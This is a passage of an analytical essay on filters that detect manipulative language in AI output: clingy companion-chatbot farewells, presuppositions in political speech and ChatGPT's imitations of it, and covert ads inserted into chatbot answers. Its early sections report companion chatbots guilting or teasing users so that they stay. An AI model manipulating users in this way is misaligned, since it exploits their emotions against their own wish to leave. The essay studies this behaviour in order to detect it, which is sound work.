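| "No, you're not going," after grabbing the user's arm | Bald, on record | "not going", "grabs you" | You're not going mad, it really is that late. |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | On record, with positive politeness | "don't leave", "need you" | Don't leave your umbrella behind this time! |
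| "You're leaving already?" | Off record | "leaving", "already" | Midnight already! Sleep well. |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | Off record | "before you go", "one more thing" | Before you go, good luck tomorrow! |

The intent behind these strategies can be disputed. The curiosity hook, for example, accepts the goodbye and plays down the imposition, both marks of negative politeness, but it never asks the user to stay. If challenged, a company could say its chatbot was only being friendly.

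No one seems to have published a count of how often these words occur in ordinary warm farewells. "Grabs you" and "please don't leave" are probably rare in such farewells, so a list could catch them with few false alarms, except in role-play where the user has asked for a dramatic scene. "Already" and "before you go" are common in friendly speech.

A phrase filter's precision depends heavily on how often the tactic is used. In the audit, about 58 of the 1,000 replies from the five apps used fear of missing out, and 626 were not manipulative. Suppose "before you go" appears in half of those 58 and in 2% of the 626. A filter for the phrase would correctly flag about 29 of these replies and wrongly flag about 13, a precision of about 70%. If a general assistant used the tactic in only 5 of every 1,000 farewells, and the rest were harmless, precision would fall to about 11%.

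A developer could use a list like the one for users' goodbyes to turn the filter on only when a user is leaving. This would reduce false matches on "already", which can occur anywhere in a chat. It would help less with "before you go", which people mostly say when parting.

Farewells that use personal details are even harder to catch with a list of phrases, because their most affecting words differ from one user to the next and can't be listed in advance. The News International's *ChatGPT's 'fake goodbye' trend goes viral* (2026) describes users who jokingly told ChatGPT that they were about to delete the app. The chatbot replied with farewells that drew on dates, events and small habits from their past conversations. In one, it said it had counted about 900 uses of the word "CHAT" in the user's history. Such replies may make leaving harder, or they may only be playing along with the joke.

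Laws in Washington and Oregon define the problem by what a reply does and when, rather than by its wording. The Washington State Legislature's bill text covers simulating "loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* explains that operators must take reasonable measures against this if they know a user is a minor or if the chatbot is directed to minors. Oregon bars chatbots from simulating emotional distress when a minor wants to stop, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

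A developer could put such a definition into an LLM judge's prompt and give the judge both the user's goodbye and the app's reply. "I need you!" fits the definition well. The curiosity hook shows no distress, so a judge that applied only this definition would probably let through the reply that kept users chatting longest.

### The price of a veiled bribe

In *The logic of indirect speech*, Pinker, Nowak and Lee use a game to explain the appeal of off-record wording. A police officer has stopped a driver for running a red light. The driver can say nothing and take the ticket, offer an open bribe ("If you let me go without a ticket, I'll pay you $50"), or offer a veiled one ("So maybe the best thing would be to take care of it here").

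He doesn't know whether the officer is honest. A corrupt officer accepts either bribe. An honest one arrests him for the open bribe, but only writes the ticket after the veiled one. If *q* is the share of officers who are honest, the driver's expected costs are:

silence = ticket

open bribe = *q* × arrest + (1 − *q*) × bribe

veiled bribe = *q* × ticket + (1 − *q*) × bribe

Pinker and colleagues put a price only on the bribe. Suppose that the ticket costs $150 and an arrest costs $2,000.

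| Honest officers | Silence | Open bribe | Veiled bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $150 | $69.50 | $51 |
| 5% | $150 | $147.50 | $55 |
| 50% | $150 | $1,025 | $100 |
| 90% | $150 | $1,805 | $140 |

If half the officers are honest, for example, the veiled bribe costs an average of 0.5 × $150 + 0.5 × $50 = $100. The open bribe costs less than silence only if fewer than about 5.1% of officers are honest ((150 − 50) ÷ (2,000 − 50)). The veiled bribe is the cheapest choice whenever some officers are honest and others are not.

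This result depends on the honest officer's restraint. He understands the veiled bribe, but innocent drivers sometimes say the same thing, and he could be charged with false arrest if the case fails in court. If half the officers are honest and they arrest a share *r* of the drivers who offer veiled bribes, the veiled bribe costs $100 + $925 × *r*. The driver would then do better to stay silent once *r* exceeds about 5.4%.

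A filter that blocks only explicit wording passes a companion app's "You're leaving already?" because the question matches no listed pattern, whatever its purpose. An honest officer also lets a driver's veiled bribe go unpunished, but he understands what the driver meant. The app faces less uncertainty than the driver because the same filter checks every reply, always blocking listed wording and passing the rest.

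The developer has less reason than the officer to be lenient, because a false alarm does much less harm than a false arrest. If the app replaces a harmless reply with "Goodbye and take care", the user loses a little warmth. A precision of 70% would be far too low for arrests but may be acceptable for replacing replies. At 11%, about eight in nine of the replaced replies would have been harmless, and users might well find the companion cold.

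The users in the experiments behaved somewhat like the officers. The two on-record replies, restraint and emotional neglect, kept people talking but raised their intention to quit to 74 and 70. The curiosity hook and the premature-exit reply also kept people talking, and their intention to quit stayed close to the neutral level. The pressure-to-respond reply ("You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!") also contained no open request to stay, but it raised the intention to quit to 60, so an off-record reply can still annoy people if it sounds like an accusation.

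### How far the game applies to chatbots

A language model can write clingy replies to a goodbye without weighing costs as the driver in the game does. It may write them because it learned from stories and chats in which people do the same. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the replies come from training, developers' prompts or something else.

Training could produce the same result without a speaker planning it. If a developer rewarded long sessions and penalised whatever the filter flagged, off-record pressure would be most likely to survive. The audit gives no evidence that this happened. Restraint, the most open tactic, made up about 13% of the manipulative replies, which suggests that these apps did little to discourage open wording.

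Deniability may also explain less than the game implies. Pinker and colleagues concede that no adult is really fooled by an invitation to come up and see some etchings. They add that indirect wording lets both people carry on as before if the answer is no. An open proposal becomes common knowledge (each knows that the other knows, and so on), which makes it hard to pretend that nothing happened. Lee and Pinker, in *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, tie deniability to cases where the speaker is unsure whether the hearer will be cooperative or hostile.

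Speakers also have kinder reasons to be indirect. *Speakers Use Indirect Language to Pursue Their Own Goals* gives the example of a friend who says "You don't look happy" because "You look sad" might hurt. Speakers who do want deniability may not get it. *Communication and deniability* points out that a speaker can always deny an implied meaning in theory, but some denials are far more credible than others.

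A filter that flagged every off-record farewell would have low precision if people and chatbots mostly use such wording to be kind, and much higher precision if they mostly use it to apply pressure they can later deny. The audit can't show which use is more common, because it covers apps with a commercial reason to keep people talking.

Politeness also differs between cultures. Brown and Levinson (1978), in *Universals in language usage*, built a universal model from a detailed study of three unrelated languages. Lim writes in *Brown and Levinson's Politeness Framework and Studies on Politeness in the 1990s* that most objections to the model concern its claim to universality. Koutlaki (2020), for example, set out to develop a framework to fit Persian.

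In some cultures, hosts are expected to protest when a guest gets up to leave, so "You're leaving already?" is polite and silence might seem rude. De Freitas and colleagues ran their experiments on American adults, so their results don't show whether users from those cultures would stay longer after that reply or find it manipulative.

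## Political speech that takes its claims for granted

A companion app that presses a user to stay is making a kind of request, but steering language can also change what readers believe without asking them to do anything. Politicians often use language this way, and linguists have studied their wording closely, so political speech is a useful test of whether a filter can find unstated claims.

### How a claim gets past a listener

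The Italian politician Giorgia Meloni told her supporters, "We'll demolish the Euromonster." Garassino, Masia and colleagues (2024) use this sentence in *Politicians vs ChatGPT* as an example of criticism by presupposition. Meloni asserts only that her side will demolish the monster, and she takes its existence for granted.

Conversation relies on common ground, the information that people assume they share. When a speaker presupposes something outside it, listeners usually add it without comment, which philosophers call accommodation. This is mostly helpful. If a colleague says "Sorry I'm late, I had to take my daughter to the dentist," nobody objects that she has never mentioned a daughter. Objecting to Meloni's "Euromonster" would require a similar interruption and shift the talk from what she promises to do to whether her description is fair. People at a rally can hardly interrupt, and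 a chatbot's user can do so only by putting aside their own question.

Several kinds of trigger can carry a political claim in this way. The examples with "stop", "realise" and "before" are invented.

| Trigger | Example | Claim taken for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Definite description | We'll demolish the Euromonster. | There is a Euromonster. |
| Change-of-state verb | We must stop punishing small firms. | Small firms are being punished. |
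| "Again" | Make America Great Again | America was great and no longer is. |
| "Realise" | Voters realise that the minister lied. | The minister lied. |
| Temporal clause | Before Brussels ruined our fisheries, this port was busy. | Brussels ruined the fisheries. |

People may also accommodate a claim because they pay little attention to it. The linguist Lombardi Vallauri argues in *Quanto siamo liberi di scegliere* ("How free are we to choose") that people examine a claim less closely when a speaker presents it as already known. He cites an experiment that asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Only a minority noticed that it should have been Noah. In another experiment, by Elizabeth Loftus, people watched a film and then read false descriptions of it. They noticed fewer of the errors when the wording presupposed them, and some of the errors later changed what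 they remembered.

These experiments support the general idea, but they used details that nobody had a reason to dispute. A voter who likes the European Union may well notice the word "Euromonster". Lombardi Vallauri thinks that even Donald Trump's supporters would reject the claim that America is no longer great if someone asserted it. That seems doubtful, since Trump often told them openly that the country was in decline.

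### Speeches by politicians and by ChatGPT

Garassino, Masia and colleagues compared presuppositions in real political speeches with those in ChatGPT-3.5's imitations. *ChatGPT for President! Presupposed content in politicians versus GPT-generated texts* (Garassino, Brocca and Masia, 2025) repeated the comparison with ChatGPT-4. The researchers told the model which politician to imitate, gave it a few lines of a real speech and asked it to continue.

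| | 2024 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| French politicians | Macron, Le Pen | Macron, Le Pen |
| Italian politicians | Meloni, Zingaretti | Meloni, Schlein |
| Texts | 8 real, 8 generated | 8 real, 8 generated |
| Presuppositions counted | 388 | 278 |
| Share from the two main triggers, politicians | 70% | About 65% |
| Share from the two main triggers, ChatGPT | 80% | Over 80% |

The researchers counted only "potentially manipulative" presuppositions, whose content is questionable or false. The 2024 study illustrates the distinction with two phrases from Italian politicians that share the same grammar. The first, "the absence of international tourism", was a fact during the lockdowns of 2020. The second, "the lack of freedom in Italy", is closer to a slogan.

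In both studies, ChatGPT's texts contained more of these presuppositions, relative to their length, than the politicians' did. The two main triggers were definite descriptions, which were more common in the real speeches, and change-of-state verbs, which were more common in ChatGPT's. The researchers also sorted the presuppositions according to whether they were used to criticise opponents, praise oneself, praise others or take a stance on an issue. Politicians often used them to criticise, as when Meloni spoke of "this soulless Europe". ChatGPT mostly used them to take a stance. Garassino and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's efforts to make the model less adversarial may explain the difference.

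ChatGPT also repeated itself. In the 2024 study, it wrote some version of "build a better future" for all four politicians, from left to right. In the later study, six common change-of-state verbs, including "defend", "protect" and "build", appeared 51 times in ChatGPT's texts and 18 times in the real speeches, which were almost 50% longer. Relative to length, ChatGPT used them about four times as often.

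Part of ChatGPT's higher count may therefore reflect its frequent use of stock phrases. "Build a better future" presupposes that the better future doesn't exist yet, which is unlikely to mislead anyone. Neither study tested whether the presuppositions changed readers' minds. Both used small sets of texts and models that are now old, and rally speeches written on request are weak evidence of how often a chatbot takes claims for granted when giving everyday advice.

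The two researchers who did the coding didn't measure how well they agreed on which presuppositions were potentially manipulative, which is the judgement a filter would have to make. They listed these presuppositions independently, discussed the cases that only one of them had listed, and dropped any they couldn't agree on. They then measured their agreement on the trigger and function of each remaining presupposition. In the 2024 study, agreement averaged about 0.9 or higher for triggers and about 0.65 for functions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

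### Searching for the triggers

Suppose a lexical filter flags every "the", every "again", any form of "stop", "start", "begin", "finish", "continue", "know" or "realise", and every "when", "before" or "after". It catches all five political examples in the table of triggers, a recall of 100%. The following invented notice is a test of its precision:

The library on Mill Street reopens on Monday. The builders have finished the roof, and the staff will start moving the books after the paint dries. When the work began in March, nobody knew that the pipes needed replacing. Visitors should use the side door until noon.

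| Pattern | Matches |
|---|---|
| "The" | 9 |
| "Stop", "start", "begin", "finish", "continue" | 3 |
| "When", "before", "after" | 2 |
| "Again" | 1 |
| "Know", "realise" | 1 |

The filter raises 16 flags in 48 words. The flagged words carry presuppositions, for example that the library was open before and that the pipes needed replacing, but none of them sways the reader.

The 2024 study allows a rough estimate of the filter's precision on political speech. Its 388 presuppositions came from about 13,400 words, or 29 per 1,000. If the filter flagged the speeches at the same rate as the library notice, it would raise 333 flags per 1,000 words. Even if it caught all 29 presuppositions, its precision would be only about 9%. The speeches were in French and Italian, which use articles more freely than English, so a translated list might do worse. Questionable presuppositions are probably rarer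 in ordinary chatbot replies than at a rally, which would lower precision further.

Removing "the" from the list would cut the flags on the notice from 16 to 7, but the filter would then miss many definite descriptions, the trigger politicians use most. A better rule might flag "the" or "your" only before a hostile word. It would catch "your inhuman decree" and "the wrong allies", both from a speech by the Italian politician Elly Schlein. It would miss Marine Le Pen's "UE.RSS", which merges the French initials of the European Union and the Soviet Union, and it would miss "the Euromonster" unless someone had added that word to the list of hostile words. ChatGPT's stock phrases would be easier to list, but they are often the least misleading.

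No trigger list can separate the absence of tourists from the lack of freedom, because the difference depends on facts about Italy. A trained classifier or an LLM judge may have learned some of those facts, but it may also rely on surface cues. Garassino and colleagues describe a 2022 test of BERT and RoBERTa, two families of neural text models often fine-tuned as classifiers. On one set of sentences, the models always recognised that "no one talked about Cheryl" contradicts "it is Helena that talked about Cheryl". Their accuracy fell when the contradicting sentence didn't contain "no one", which suggests they had learned to look for those words. Both models are much older and smaller than today's LLM judges.

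### Slogans without a trigger

Implicatures depend on listeners' expectations about conversation, not on particular words. Grice called these expectations the maxims of quantity (saying enough, but no more than the conversation needs), quality (truth), relation (relevance) and manner (clarity). When a speaker seems to break a maxim but still seems to be cooperating, listeners look for an unstated meaning that would make sense of the remark.

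In Italy's 2006 election campaign, Silvio Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, used the slogan "Inheritance tax again? No, thanks." Lombardi Vallauri's explanation of it depends on relevance:

1. Forza Italia says that it doesn't want the tax back.
2. Refusing something that nobody has proposed would be irrelevant, like saying "No, thanks, I don't want any ice cream" when nobody has offered any.
3. So someone must want to bring the tax back.
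4. This is an election, and a common stereotype has the left as hostile to wealth.
5. So the left will bring back inheritance tax.

According to Lombardi Vallauri, the left's programme contained no such plan. Other posters in the series rejected "illegal immigrants at will" and more tax on "your house" in the same way.

The left had its own posters, including "Without nurseries, families don't grow." This can be read as a breach of quantity:

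1. Almost everyone already agrees with the statement, so it gives voters too little information to be worth a poster.
2. The party presumably had something more to tell them.
3. The statement would be worth making if nurseries were in danger.
4. A common stereotype has the right as hostile to the welfare state.
5. So the right will harm nurseries if it wins.

In English, the nursery slogan contains nothing on the trigger list. The tax slogan contains "again", but that word only presupposes that Italy used to have an inheritance tax, which is true. No single word signals the accusation against the left. A developer could catch the whole Forza Italia series by adding "No, thanks" to the list, but the filter would then also flag ordinary polite refusals.

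*They want to pretend not to understand* (2025) takes its title from an Italian political speech. The sentence implies that the people in question do understand and that they have a reason for pretending otherwise. A filter could search for "pretend" to detect the first implication, but no word in the sentence refers to a motive.

Even someone who spots such a message may struggle to prove it is there. Macagno (2022) writes that when manipulation relies on implicit information, it is extremely difficult to detect and assess it and, more importantly, to justify the assessment. A developer who blocked the nursery slogan would have to defend a five-step inference to a party whose explicit words only praised nurseries.

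### Did leaving it unsaid help?

The slogans are a well-known example of the idea that people accept an implied claim more readily than a stated one. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) summarises a 2020 study of them by Lombardi Vallauri and colleagues. According to the summary, voters largely left the implied claims about the left unchallenged, but "pilot versions" that stated the same claims outright met immediate resistance and seemed implausible.

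In *Quanto siamo liberi di scegliere*, Lombardi Vallauri rewrites the slogans as open assertions and argues that voters would have seen at once that these were exaggerated or false. That is plausible, but it is a linguist's judgement about how voters would react. The comparison would be good evidence if researchers had shown both versions to comparable groups of voters and measured their reactions, but he describes no pilot, and the summary mentions no such groups and gives no figures.

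Voters who didn't challenge a slogan may not have believed it either. Some may have missed the accusation, and others may have taken it as normal campaigning. The open version also differs in tone, since "No, thanks" is light and "The left will bring back inheritance tax" is an attack. Lombardi Vallauri takes the use of "Slaves of Europe? No, thanks" in 2018 by the League, another Italian party, as a sign that the strategy still worked, and it shows at least that the party thought it would.

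A better test would randomly assign voters to see one version or the other, then ask them what they thought the left was planning. The companion-app experiments came closer to this by assigning replies at random. Unlike the curiosity hook, openly clingy replies put people off the app.

### Arguments with a missing step

An enthymeme is an argument that leaves a premise or its conclusion unstated. Pastor and Oostdijk selected 1,482 tweets about COVID-19 and immigration from an existing dataset and had people mark those that contained an enthymeme with controversial content. In one, the writer argues that the vaccine's protection was unproven because "Birx says it wasn't proven". The argument depends on the unstated premise that Deborah Birx, who had coordinated the White House's response to the pandemic, is in a position to know.

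Pastor and Oostdijk define this formally. *P* stands for the stated premises, *c* for the conclusion, and Δ for whatever the reader has to add. The symbol ⊢ means "logically entails", and ⊬ means "does not entail".

Stated argument: *P* ⊬ *c*

Completed argument: *P* ∪ Δ ⊢ *c*

On its own, this test is too easy to pass, because anyone can complete any argument by adding "if these premises are true, so is the conclusion". The annotators therefore generally had to choose missing premises that fit a recognised pattern of reasoning, such as trusting someone in a position to know. The Birx argument then needs two more premises: that she is in such a position, and that what such a person says about the subject is true.

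Other tweets leave their conclusion unstated. One says that "we must stop the trade in people" and that the British government's New Plan for Immigration will target smugglers, leaving the reader to conclude that the plan deserves support. A filter that searched for "must" would flag the uncontroversial demand to stop people smuggling but miss the implied call to support the plan.

Annotators often disagreed about which tweets contained an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise or conclusion. At least three people annotated each tweet, and their agreement was 0.516 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. While the researchers were developing the instructions, agreement among three annotators started at 0.018. It improved once they had to write out each premise and conclusion, and reached 0.454 when the researchers also defined more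 precisely which topics counted. It then fell to 0.310 in the last practice set, partly because one annotator had runs of careless answers.

Some of the remaining disagreement is probably genuine, because readers bring different assumptions to a tweet and fill its gaps differently. Measured recall therefore depends partly on who labeled the test data. A filter that matched one careful annotator perfectly would still appear to miss cases and raise false alarms when tested against another's labels.

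Pastor and Oostdijk trained models on labels that preserved the annotators' disagreement about each tweet, rather than only the majority's answer. In preliminary experiments, these models found enthymemes better than models trained on majority votes, and they improved most on the tweets that had divided the annotators. A filter built this way could estimate what share of readers would see a hidden premise, and the developer could decide how large a share should trigger a flag.

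## Advertisements written into chatbot answers

Researchers who study advertising in AI answers mostly avoid the disagreements over labels that complicated the study of political tweets, because they have a language model write ads into ordinary answers and so know which answers contain one. They can also ask the model for either an open sales pitch or a passing mention of the same product, and measure how many more ads a filter misses when the product is only mentioned in passing.

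### Advertising in chatbots today

Google announced in October 2024 that it would put ads in AI Overviews, its AI-written summaries of search results, according to Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT at the start of 2026, as KESQ's *Ads have arrived in ChatGPT* (2026) reports. By October, advertisers in 63 countries could buy them, according to Torossian's *Ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

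In September, OpenAI announced a test of "Sponsored Agents" in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. After clicking an ad, a user can chat with an agent that a business sponsors. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI now accepts some health and finance ads and that it changed its ad rules four times between March and August.

An ad is harder to notice if the model writes it into the answer. Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, call this generated native advertising, after the "native" ads that newspapers design to look like articles. Many jurisdictions require advertisers to disclose all advertising, but the disclosure need not be prominent. In January 2026, the researchers wrote that no company had yet deployed such ads in chatbot answers and that they knew of no public dataset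 of real ones, so they tested detectors on imitations.

### How the ads got into the answers

The imitations come from a public dataset called Webis Generated Native Ads 2025. Of its 44,727 answers, 30,731 are ordinary ones from four search assistants, which write answers from web pages they look up. The other 13,996 contain an inserted ad. Most of the dataset's 9,062 questions are commercial, such as "What are good last minute travel deals?" The dataset's creators ran the questions through a search engine and collected 11,613 real products and services from the sponsored results, each with an advertiser and some claims about it. They then prompted several language models to insert one into an answer.

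Touché's *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2026* includes one of the results. A user asks for a budget-friendly cold brew coffee maker, and the assistant recommends three. The inserted ad follows, with a question about whether the user would also like cold brew on the go and praise for a bottle from Bird & Blend Tea Co. The bottle is described as "versatile", a word the original answer had already used for one of the coffee makers.

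The labels record whether the researchers inserted an ad, which can differ from whether the answer promotes something. *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search* (2024), which introduced an earlier version of the dataset, also found advertising-like language in the assistants' ordinary answers, especially where they had reused text from a brand's website. Under these labels, flagging such a passage counts as a false alarm, though some users might want it flagged. The same sentence could also be copied without payment in one answer and be a paid ad in another. A detector that reads only the text can't distinguish the two, just as it couldn't tell when "The clinic closes at five" was advice.

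### Four styles of advertisement

The prompts for the original ads specified where to place the ad and how to phrase it, for example as a follow-up question or a call to action. Heineking and colleagues had the 1,904 ads in the test set rewritten in four styles to test whether detectors trained on the original ads would recognise others.

The styles combine two distinctions from marketing research. An overt ad is meant to attract attention, for instance with very positive words or by taking up much of the answer, while a covert one might mention the product as one option among several. A rational appeal lists features such as price or battery life, and an emotional appeal is meant to evoke feelings such as joy, nostalgia or fear. The invented examples below would appear in an answer about what to pack for a first camping trip.

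| | Rational appeal | Emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | The Orrin lantern is the best you can buy: 40 hours on one charge, at half the price of its rivals! | Make your first night under the stars unforgettable with the magical glow of the Orrin lantern! |
| Covert | You'll need a head torch or a small lantern. The Orrin, for one, runs for 40 hours on a charge. | After dark, people tend to gather round a lantern like the Orrin and tell stories until late. |

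For each style, the older models that had written the training ads produced one test set, and newer models, including GPT-5 mini and two Llama 4 models, produced another. The newer models also wrote a set from the original prompts, which brought the total to nine new test sets. Only the wording of the ads changed between sets, while the product, the claims about it, the question and the surrounding answer stayed the same. Every set also used the same 4,316 ordinary answers, so each detector raised the same number of false alarms every time.

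Heineking and colleagues treat the lower detection rates for covert ads as a sign that the models had followed the style instructions. This reasoning is partly circular, since the study also uses those rates to show that covert ads are harder to detect. Ratings from human readers would better test whether the covert ads were less noticeable.

### From word lists to tags on every word

The simplest detector looked for words marked as positive or overstated in the General Inquirer, a set of word lists from the 1960s sorted by category. It did worse than random guessing. The researchers don't explain why, but the coffee answer suggests that responses to shopping questions praise products, and so use positive words, whether or not anyone has inserted an ad.

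They then let the training data choose the words, taking the 200 with the highest mutual information with the advertising label. Mutual information measures how much the presence or absence of a word reveals about whether the text is an ad:

information = Σ P(w, a) × log₂ [P(w, a) ÷ (P(w) × P(a))]

The sum covers the four combinations of word present or absent (*w*) and ad or no ad (*a*). It is zero if the word is equally common in both kinds of text. Suppose half of all sentences are ads. A word found in 60% of the ads and 40% of the other sentences scores about 0.03 bits. A word found in 20% of the ads and 2% of the others scores about 0.07 bits. A fairly rare word can therefore be more useful than a common word of praise. The 200-word list did better than the General Inquirer but worse than every other detector, though the study gives no scores for the list or the General Inquirer.

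The next two detectors also work from words alone, but they learn how to combine them. The random forest records which words from a selected vocabulary occur in a sentence, ignoring their order. It passes this record through many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about words, and combines their results. The support-vector machine (SVM) represents each word as a fixed list of 300 numbers, with similar lists for words used in similar ways. It averages these lists over a sentence and classifies the sentence by which side of a learned boundary the average falls on.

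Both detectors flag a whole answer if they flag any sentence in it, so false alarms become more likely as answers get longer. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of ordinary sentences, and its errors are independent, it wrongly flags 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of ordinary answers with *n* sentences. With an error rate of 5% per sentence, it would wrongly flag about 40% of ordinary ten-sentence answers.

The sentence classifiers are neural models that take two sentences as input. The researchers trained them to predict whether one follows the other in an answer without ads. The study tested three classifiers, built on MiniLM, MPNet and ModernBERT.

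The token classifiers read the whole answer and tag each token (a word or part of a word). In "The Orrin lantern from Fellside runs for 40 hours", a classifier should tag "Orrin lantern" as the item, "Fellside" as the advertiser and the remaining words as other advertising text. It tags everything that isn't part of the ad as "outside". The first token of each stretch gets a slightly different tag to show where one stretch ends and another begins. The researchers built one token classifier on BERT and one on ModernBERT.

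### What each detector caught

The table shows recall on the original test ads and on ads the newer models wrote in each of the four styles. The false-positive rates are calculated from the study's precision and recall.

| Detector | False-positive rate | Original ads | Overt emotional | Overt rational | Covert emotional | Covert rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 40% | 81.2% | 72.4% | 62.7% | 55.2% | 50.8% |
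| Random forest | 5% | 91.4% | 71.1% | 67.4% | 43.1% | 43.0% |
| MiniLM, sentences | 1.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, sentences | 0.3% | 92.6% | 94.9% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| ModernBERT, sentences | 1.6% | 97.7% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 80.8% |
| BERT, tokens | 0.6% | 98.3% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, tokens | 0.2% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% |

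The random forest caught 91% of the original ads and wrongly flagged about 5% of ordinary answers, so learned word patterns can evidently find ads that resemble those in the training data. But it caught less than half of the covert ads written by the newer models. The SVM's 50.8% on covert rational ads is worse than it looks, because a filter that flagged 40% of answers at random would catch about 40% of the ads.

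For each detector, the researchers used an odds ratio, where 1 means no change, to test whether the change in recall was larger than chance would explain. MiniLM caught 1,785 of the original ads and missed 119, odds of 15 to 1. On covert emotional ads by the newer models, it caught 1,355 and missed 549, odds of about 2.5 to 1. Dividing the second odds by the first gives an odds ratio of about 0.165, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.20.

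The style of the ads affected recall more than which models wrote them. MiniLM's recall fell from 93.8% to 87.1% when the newer models followed the original prompts. It fell to 70.9% when the older models wrote covert rational ads, and to 62.7% when the newer models wrote them. The random forest's recall in the same three conditions was 72.1%, 46.1% and 43.0%.

In matched comparisons, overt ads were significantly easier to detect than covert ones in 26 of 28 cases, and emotional ads were easier than rational ones in 20 of 28. Heineking and colleagues suggest that a model needs extra vocabulary for an emotional story, which gives a detector more to find. Their neural detectors mostly did better on overt emotional ads than on the original ads, although their training included no examples of that style.

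Ads make up 31% of the test set. If only 2% of answers contained an ad, and all the ads were covert, rational and written by the newer models, precision would be about 14% for the random forest, about 56% for MiniLM and about 90% for the ModernBERT token classifier.

Speed also matters, since an ad blocker would ideally run on the user's own phone or laptop. Heineking and colleagues included the random forest and the SVM partly for this reason, and they think such models may still be useful on devices that can't run the neural ones.

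### The Touché competition

Touché is a recurring research competition on argumentation and persuasion. In 2025, one of its tasks asked entrants to detect ads in search assistants' answers. *Overview of Touché 2025* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2025) describes the results.

Entrants could develop their detectors on the 2024 dataset, which has about 17,000 answers from two assistants. The organisers then tested the detectors on 6,748 unpublished answers from the 2025 collection, 2,055 of which contained ads. The test answers came from four assistants, and a wider range of models had written the ads. Four teams entered twelve detectors, and the organisers added four simple ones for comparison.

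The organisers ranked the detectors by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (team JU-NLP) | 78.8% | 75.8% | 0.773 |
| DeBERTa, large (Git Gud) | 98.3% | 47.3% | 0.639 |
| DeBERTa with extra training examples (TeamCMU) | 94.5% | 47.9% | 0.636 |
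| MiniLM (organisers) | 72.8% | 48.2% | 0.580 |
| MPNet (Pirate Passau) | 39.9% | 91.7% | 0.556 |
| Word weights (Pirate Passau) | 39.5% | 73.4% | 0.514 |
| MPNet, first version (JU-NLP) | 30.5% | 100% | 0.467 |
| Word probabilities, lowest threshold (organisers) | 30.7% | 96.8% | 0.467 |
| Llama 3.1, prompted (Pirate Passau) | 50.0% | 0.0% | 0.001 |

DeBERTa and MPNet are both neural text models. JU-NLP's first MPNet entry seems to have flagged almost every answer, because its precision equals the share of answers that contain ads. Flagging every answer therefore gives an F1 of 0.467 on this test, and the organisers' word-probability filter scored no higher at its lowest threshold.

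The winner might not be the best choice in practice because it wrongly flagged about 9% of ordinary answers, while Git Gud's large DeBERTa wrongly flagged about 0.4%. If 2% of answers contained ads, about 15% of the answers the winner flagged would contain ads, compared with about 73% for Git Gud's model. However, Git Gud's model would still miss more than half of the ads.

*A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Advanced NLP Approaches for Advertisement Classification* (Al Bouhairi and Alhamzeh, 2025) describes Pirate Passau's entries, which ranged from word weights to prompted language models. The Llama 3.1 entry flagged only two of the 6,748 answers. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about current LLM judges.

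*JU-NLP at Touché* (Dutta, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) reports that the team's two detection methods reached F1 scores of 0.99 to 1.00 before the official test, but the team's best entry scored 0.773 on the test itself.

Kim, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *TeamCMU at Touché*, give a likely reason for such gaps. A simple DeBERTa classifier reached about 98% accuracy on held-out answers from the 2024 dataset, which suggests that its ads follow easily learned patterns. But a classifier trained only on that dataset caught just a third of the more stylistically varied ads that the team generated with another model.

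Kim and colleagues then added ads in many styles, including indirect ones, to the training data. They also added neutral passages about real products to teach the classifier to distinguish mentioning a product from promoting it. The wider training helped most with ads the team had produced itself. The version they entered caught about 90% of those, but only 48% of the ads in the official test.

The organisers also built a detector to score a separate task in which entrants wrote ads. *Advertisement in Retrieval-Augmented Generation 2025* (Heineking, Zelch and colleagues, 2025) reports that it caught 99.6% of the ads from the organisers' simplest comparison system, which all used one stock sentence containing "consider looking at". When the organisers read a sample of the entrants' answers, they found that the detector had wrongly flagged 13 ordinary ones that used "consider" and 8 with very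 positive vocabulary. More often, it had reacted to bold text or headings, which aren't persuasive wording.

### Why the token classifier held up

Heineking and colleagues think processing the whole answer helped the token classifiers. Such a model can connect each word to every other word, so it can detect, for instance, that a positive adjective refers to a product name. Larger detectors also tended to do better, but size probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same model, ModernBERT, caught 80.8% of covert rational ads by the newer models as a sentence classifier and 98.9% as a token classifier. The token classifiers' training labels may also have helped, because they marked which words belonged to the ad.

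Another likely reason, which the study did not test, is that even a covert ad names its product, as the prompt for covert rational ads required. A brand name with a claim or two attached is a pattern that can remain when the style changes. The classifier probably wasn't just recalling names from training, because the training and test sets had no ads in common.

The Touché organisers' analysis of their own detector's mistakes gives this idea some support. The detector missed 20 ads in which the product was something general, such as "health insurance plan", with no brand, and the answer attached the advertiser's claims to something else. It missed another 20 in which the product was almost identical to the subject of the question, such as a PlayStation 4 console in an answer about playing online on a PS4. In both groups, the product's name did little to make the ad stand out. However, this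 was a different detector, and the organisers read only a sample of the answers.

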